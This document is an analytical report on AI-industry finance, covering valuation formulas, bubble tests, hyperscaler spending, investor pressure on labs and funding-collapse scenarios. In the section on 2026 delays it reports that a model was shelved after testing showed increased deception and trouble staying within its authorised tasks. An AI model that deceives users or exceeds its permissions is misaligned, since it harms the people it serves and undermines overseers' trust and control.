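price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − yearly growth of payouts)

A share that will pay $4 next year, with payouts growing 6% a year indefinitely, is worth $100 to investors who require a 10% return. If they come to expect 7% growth, it is worth about $133. If they still expect 6% growth but require an 11% return, it is worth $80.

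A high valuation matters most to a lab that has to sell shares to pay its bills. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion in a year. To raise that much, a lab has to sell a 5.5% stake if investors value it at $800 billion after the sale, and a 22% stake if they value it at $200 billion. Few owners would agree to give up 22% every year.

The loop can also enlarge a funding cut. Suppose investors give a lab $10 billion less than it planned for. Its next model is weaker and earns less than expected, so investors hold back another $5 billion the year after, then $2.5 billion, and so on. The total funding lost is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $20 billion. If each cut led to another one 90% as large, the total would be $100 billion. The ratio of each cut to the one before is probably small for Microsoft, which has many other customers, and much larger for OpenAI, whose costs are about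 twice its revenue.

### The required return and the amount worth building

In the revenue formula from the previous section, raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases the revenue that the four largest hyperscalers need for their 2026 spending from about $275 billion to $336 billion a year.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much spending a revenue forecast justifies. If the companies expect $275 billion of revenue, they can justify spending $730 billion at a required return of 10%, but only about $600 billion at 15%. That increase in the required return would cut justified spending by 18%, even if expectations about AI's abilities stayed the same.

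Interest rates alone have moved much less than that. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5.30% in October 2026, its highest since 2002, and fell back to 4.94% by October 29, according to the Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Each extra percentage point of required return raises the revenue the four companies need by about $12 billion, or 4%. This only slightly slows companies that pay for most of their equipment from profits. It slows a neocloud more, because a neocloud borrows most of the price of its chips and has no older business to cover the extra interest.

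### What share prices reveal

In mid-October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 19.0 times the profits that analysts forecast for the next twelve months, according to *AI Bubble*, an investor guide from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. Those profits equaled 5.3% of the price, about the same as the yield on a government bond that month. People who could lend safely to the government at that rate would buy shares only if they expected profits to keep growing. Part of that growth would come from inflation, which raises profits but not the payments on an ordinary bond.

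Another common measure, the Shiller ratio, divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Econofact puts it close to its dot-com peak. The two ratios differ so much because profits have grown quickly. For example, a company's yearly profit might rise steadily from $1 to $10 a share over ten years, with analysts expecting $11 next year. At 19 times that forecast, its shares would cost $209 each, which is 38 times the ten-year average profit of $5.50. Investors who expect profits to fall back will therefore consider the shares more expensive than those who trust the forecast.

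Professional forecasters disagree in the same way. CEIBS cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from October 2025 that share prices implied implausibly high long-run dividend growth, though not as high as in 2000. In August 2026, economists writing for the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded from research on past technological revolutions that a correction in share prices was likely.

### Tests for explosive prices

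Some economists look for bubbles in the way prices move. They fit an equation such as

price today = δ × price yesterday + a random change

If δ is 1, past prices do not help predict the next change. If δ is above 1, the price grows faster the higher it gets. With δ = 1.002 a day, it rises by about 65% in a year of trading. A buyer who pays more than a company's future cash flows are worth can profit only by selling to someone else for more, so they need the price to keep rising like this.

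Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies for bubbles. Their test allows for changing volatility. Older versions assume constant volatility, so a turbulent month can look like a bubble. Sarkar and Wells dated the start of a bubble to when their statistic rose above a threshold and stayed there for two months, and its end to when the statistic fell below another threshold for one month.

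| Share or index | Explosive period begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still going when the data stop in 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still going when the data stop in 2026 |
| Micron (memory chips) | October 2025 | Still going when the data stop in 2026 |
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None | None |

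They found no lasting episode at Microsoft, Apple or Amazon. In a separate check on the whole period since 2022, their test classed six of the twelve shares as explosive, while the older test classed eleven as explosive.

The Nvidia result shows that an "explosive" share price is not necessarily "overpriced". Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 at the start of 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed end of the bubble. The test had found a period of fast acceleration that ended without a crash. The evidence for most of the other companies is also weak. The threshold gives a false alarm about one time in ten, so one of the twelve shares could easily have been included by chance. Sarkar and Wells could rule out δ = 1 with 95% confidence only for Micron.

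A new technology can also make prices explosive without speculation. If it raises profits slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, the value of those future profits can speed up in the same way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with such a technology and no bubble. A widely used bubble test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the samples. It did so in 93% when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

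They then estimated how much of real share prices productivity, IT investment and patents could explain, subtracted that part, and tested the rest for explosive growth. They found it in the dot-com boom from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash. They found none in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, though there were signs of it in the shares of Tesla and Apple.

That is only partly reassuring, because the main worry about AI is that companies are investing too much in IT, and this method counts IT investment as a reason for high prices. A speculative boom that paid for more data centres would therefore look justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat their result as a limit on how much explosive growth remains unexplained, not as proof that there is no speculation. The two papers also disagree about individual companies, since Sarkar and Wells found nothing at Tesla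 or Apple after 2022.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose combining such tests with estimates of company value, measures of hype, and a check on whether data centres pay for themselves, but they ran none of the tests. They judge from other people's evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They expect the worst excesses in private companies, application software and speculative data-centre projects. Tests on listed shares cannot check that, because start-ups have no daily share price.

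Greenwood and colleagues found that after an industry's shares rise very sharply, a crash becomes more likely, but average returns are not necessarily lower. An investor could therefore expect a fair chance of a crash in AI shares and still reasonably hold them.

### Bubble-like prices without error

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2009 that shares in a new technology can rise and then crash even if nobody makes a mistake. At first only a few small companies use the technology, so investors can spread their risk across many other holdings and do not ask for much extra return. Good news then raises expected profits and share prices. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, everyone's wealth comes to depend on it. Investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they demand a higher return, which lowers prices. Near the end of the technological revolution,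 this effect can outweigh the good news about profits, so prices fall even though the technology is succeeding.

If this is right, AI's success would raise the cost of capital for the companies building it. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) rerun the original model and argue that this outcome is unlikely. The crash appears in the simple version, where the economy either adopts the technology on one fixed date, eight years after it arrives, or never does. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption. In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt the technology whenever it is ready, and prices rise steadily.

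Their approximation explains the difference. In the model, the price depends partly on the share of the remaining time that investors expect to pass before adoption. Suppose cutting this share from 100% to zero lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.5. If the share drops from 90% to 10% within a few weeks, the price falls by a third. If it drops by ten percentage points a year, the price falls by about 5% a year, which rising profits can easily outweigh.

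Gutierrez and Ready also compared the theory with data. If Pástor and Veronesi were right, dot-com shares should have fallen while profits were still improving, but profits fell too. From October 2022 to December 2025, the profits and share prices of companies held by five AI funds rose together. Gutierrez and Ready argue that by then adoption was far enough along for the higher required return to show up. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can measure the chance of adoption directly, but it fits the dot-com result.

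In both versions of the model, the ratio of share prices to companies' book value falls as the technology spreads. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg column, presents this as the simplest lesson for AI shares. But share prices can rise while such ratios fall. For example, if a company's profit per share grows from $5 to $10 while its share price falls from 40 to 25 times that profit, the price rises from $200 to $250.

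### Different prices for shares and loans

Private loans to AI companies in 2025 cost almost the same as loans to other companies, although AI companies' shares were priced for exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues found that lenders had security for 46% of the AI loans and 48% of the others, and that both kinds lasted a little under five years. They found no gap in cost after adjusting for the loan terms and the type of borrower.

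A company can have a high share price and risky debt at the same time, because uncertainty about its future value benefits shareholders at the lenders' expense. Suppose a company owes $50 billion and will turn out to be worth either $400 billion or $20 billion, with equal odds. Its shares are worth $175 billion on average, and its lenders can expect to recover $35 billion. If the company were certain to be worth $210 billion, the average of those two outcomes, its shares would be worth only $160 billion and its lenders would recover the full $50 billion.

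If shareholders were paying for large but uncertain profits, AI loans should have carried higher interest rates than other loans, and lower rates if they were paying for reliable profits. The rates were nearly identical, which suggests that lenders in 2025 gave little thought to AI. By the autumn of 2026 they were distinguishing sharply between borrowers, and CoreWeave's unsecured notes yielded about 18%.

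### Share-price reactions in 2026

If investors set the pace, share prices should react to news about spending, and companies should then change their plans. The 2026 results allow a rough check of both.

| Company | News about spending | News about the business | Share price | Spending plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April | Raised its 2026 budget | None needed to explain the fall | Fell | Raised again by October, to $135–145 billion |
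| Alphabet, October 28 | Spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, less than forecast | Revenue and profit below forecasts | Down 12.6% the next day | Unchanged at $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft, October 28 | Spent less than forecast | Azure grew 48%, more than forecast | Up about 3–4% in late trading | Cut from $175 billion to $170 billion |
| Oracle, October 28 | Forecast a decline from mid-2028 | Long-term targets unchanged | Up 10.7% | Peak still to come |
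| Amazon, October 29 | Repeated its $220 billion budget | Revenue and profit below forecasts | Down about 7% in late trading | Unchanged |

The fall in Alphabet's share price was the worst since its shares began trading more than twenty years ago, and took about $500 billion off its value. Concern about spending does not fully explain it. Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, reports that analysts had expected about $55 billion of capital expenditure, which was more than Alphabet spent. But its operating profit was $2.6 billion below forecasts, and its long-term debt had risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year. According to Chittum, Google's search revenue grew by 12%, where analysts had expected 15%, so fear of losing searches to chatbots is as good an explanation as concern about spending.

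Either way, investors were reacting to more than one poor quarter. The $500 billion fall is nearly fifty times a full year's profit shortfall at that rate. Under the price formula, their long-run view had to change only a little. If Alphabet's required return was four percentage points above its expected growth rate, widening the gap to about 4.6 points is enough to cause a fall of this size.

Microsoft, by contrast, reported faster growth in Azure and lower spending, which 罗 thinks eased worries about the cost of AI. But investors overlooked that its backlog of signed contracts was $677 billion, below the $706 billion analysts had expected, and that new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier.

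Oracle is the clearest case, because almost everything it announced concerned spending and borrowing. It left its 2030 revenue and profit targets unchanged from a year earlier, though some analysts had hoped it would raise them. According to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, Oracle promised that free cash flow would turn positive in the first half of 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in the following financial year, when analysts had expected it to be negative. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money before 2030, half in shares and half in debt, on top of a $20 billion share sale it had already completed. Its shares rose by as much as 14% during the day, according to Dina's *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (2026).

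In June, by contrast, investors had reacted badly to Oracle's AI spending even though its revenue and profit beat forecasts, according to *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (Wheatley, 2026). In October they reacted well, with Oracle's targets unchanged. For Oracle, at least, investors seem to have worried more about spending than sales.

### Whether the companies changed their plans

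None of the five companies cut its 2026 spending in response to a fall in its share price. Alphabet kept its budget when it reported the poor results. Wheatley writes that Alphabet's finance chief also repeated a plan to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, though 罗, writing about the same results, mentions only a large increase. Microsoft made a small cut because of suppliers' delays, and it expects its spending to speed up again in 2027.

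The revenue formula suggests why a big fall in the share price may have so little effect on spending. If Alphabet's fall came entirely from a higher required return, the 0.6-point rise would add only 2–3% to the revenue its data centres have to earn, which would matter little to a company that still cannot meet demand. If the fall came from investors' doubts about its search business, building fewer data centres might make the problem worse.

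Alphabet's founders and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta hold most of the votes in their companies, so other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot replace the managers.

Investors have led companies to change their spending plans before. In October 2022 Meta's shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day, after weak results and a forecast of higher spending. Within months Meta lowered its plan for 2023, and its capital expenditure fell from $31 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023. Its revenue was shrinking at the time, so shareholders and managers had the same reason for caution. In 2026, by contrast, revenue was growing at all five companies.

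Unlike the other hyperscalers, Oracle needs outside money. Just before its October announcement, its shares had fallen about 60% in a year, so it would have had to sell two and a half times as many new shares as a year earlier to raise the same sum. Oracle responded by setting a limit on fundraising and a date for lower spending, though it still plans to add seven gigawatts of data centres in the next few years and bring its total above ten by mid-2028. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) describes the targets as some relief for investors. They will constrain Oracle only if the cash fails to arrive, since it would then have to miss them or build less.

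Investors' opinions restrain companies roughly in proportion to how much outside money the companies need. In 2026 those opinions barely affected Alphabet and Microsoft, affected Oracle's promises more than its construction, and mattered most to neoclouds and AI labs.

### Pressure on the labs

OpenAI pays for about half of its costs with investors' money. It can keep doing so only while investors believe that each new model will bring faster growth, which gives it a reason to release models quickly. Its run rate stalled in the autumn of 2026, so that pressure has probably increased.

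Anthropic covers most of its costs from sales, but it must keep growing fast to meet its commitments to suppliers and justify its valuation. Because most of its revenue comes from recent models, any slowdown in releases would soon affect its financial results.

Listing its shares can both add to and ease the pressure investors put on a lab. Shareholders can sell on any trading day, the company has to report every quarter, and employees who own shares can watch their wealth change by the hour. The lab must also disclose its risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it hides them. The listing brings in money that the lab does not have to raise again six months later. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who vote for a delay, but the company still has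 to fund it.

Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of delay. If all of that growth came from new models, and every later model arrived six weeks late, Anthropic would earn about $2.5 billion less in each following quarter, or 15% of its third-quarter revenue. The true cost is probably lower, because some growth comes from customers who are still learning to use older models.

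### Delays in 2026

Anthropic accepted such a delay after publishing its prospectus. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

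The pause in general release will probably cost Anthropic more than the training delay, since customers pay for models they can use. Both decisions show that a lab can slow down while it is asking investors for money. They may have been easier for Anthropic than for other labs because it was growing fast, made an adjusted profit, and had so little spare computing capacity that it was renting chips at short notice. It could therefore serve customers with chips that would have sat idle at another lab.

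The six-week delay probably changes the pace of the whole field very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because other labs keep working, and because final training runs use only about a tenth of R&D computing, so researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and train a better model in January.

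The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model showed more deception in tests and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter, and its run rate did not grow in the following two months. The missing release may have contributed, but price cuts and competition from Anthropic could also explain the lack of growth.

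Commercial interest can favor caution. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its permissions could drive away the businesses that provide most of a lab's revenue, and investors might prefer a month's delay to a public failure. A lab would face a harder test if customers liked a model and could not see why it was dangerous. Neither case from 2026 shows what a lab short of money would do with such a model.

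### What a collapse in funding would slow

Telecom companies cut their capital expenditure by about 60% in the two years after 2000. If the five largest hyperscalers made the same cut from about $795 billion a year, they would still spend around $320 billion, more than they did in 2024. The industry would therefore still buy many new chips even in a severe bust.

A cut in spending would leave existing servers in place. Roughly three quarters of what these companies spent between 2023 and 2026 came in 2025 and 2026. If servers last at least four years, most of that equipment will still work in 2029. Labs could probably rent it cheaply, because other customers would be cutting back at the same time. If rents halved, a lab with half the budget could use as much computing as before.

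The effect on development depends on how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If runs grow fivefold a year and better methods give a sixfold gain, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, methods account for slightly more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The table combines these rates with Tadepalli's formula, in which progress in methods depends on labour (to the power 0.55) and computing (to the power 0.45). The cuts in the table are hypothetical.

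| What happens to the labs | Growth of training runs | Yearly gain from methods | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding continues | Fivefold | Sixfold | 100% |
| Computing stops growing | None | Sixfold | 53% |
| R&D computing halves, but researchers and their AI assistants stay | None | 3.7-fold | 39% |
| R&D computing and research labour both halve | None | 2.4-fold | 26% |

On these assumptions, a funding collapse would therefore slow progress to between a quarter and a half of today's pace. The upper end looks more likely in the first year, when low rents would protect the labs' research, than later. Barnett found that the computation behind each major improvement in pretraining had been doubling every year, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips would gradually be able to develop fewer improvements. However, a lab whose training runs have grown slowly, as Kaplan says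 Anthropic's have, would lose less progress when that growth stops.

A collapse in investment would hurt some labs more than others. OpenAI would have to halve its costs to live on its revenue, and most of the cuts would fall on research because it must keep serving paying customers. Anthropic could continue at about its current size, and Google and Meta could fund their AI work from advertising. Frontier development would end up in fewer hands, and companies that own chips and older businesses would gain ground on independent labs.

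Governments could replace some of the lost money. The US government paid for most of the interstate highways, and it can borrow more cheaply than companies can. At the 4.94% that the United States paid to borrow in late October, the revenue formula gives $213 billion for the $730 billion of investment, instead of $275 billion. Taxpayers would bear the risk of any shortfall, and Congress would most likely cite competition with China as the reason to accept it.

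Chinese labs depend much less on American investors, so they could keep developing models while American spending fell. Their best open-weight models have been about four months behind the leading closed ones. If the pace of American progress halved and the Chinese pace did not change, the gap would close in about eight months. In practice it would probably take longer, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from the leaders' work and would have less to learn from if the leaders slowed down.
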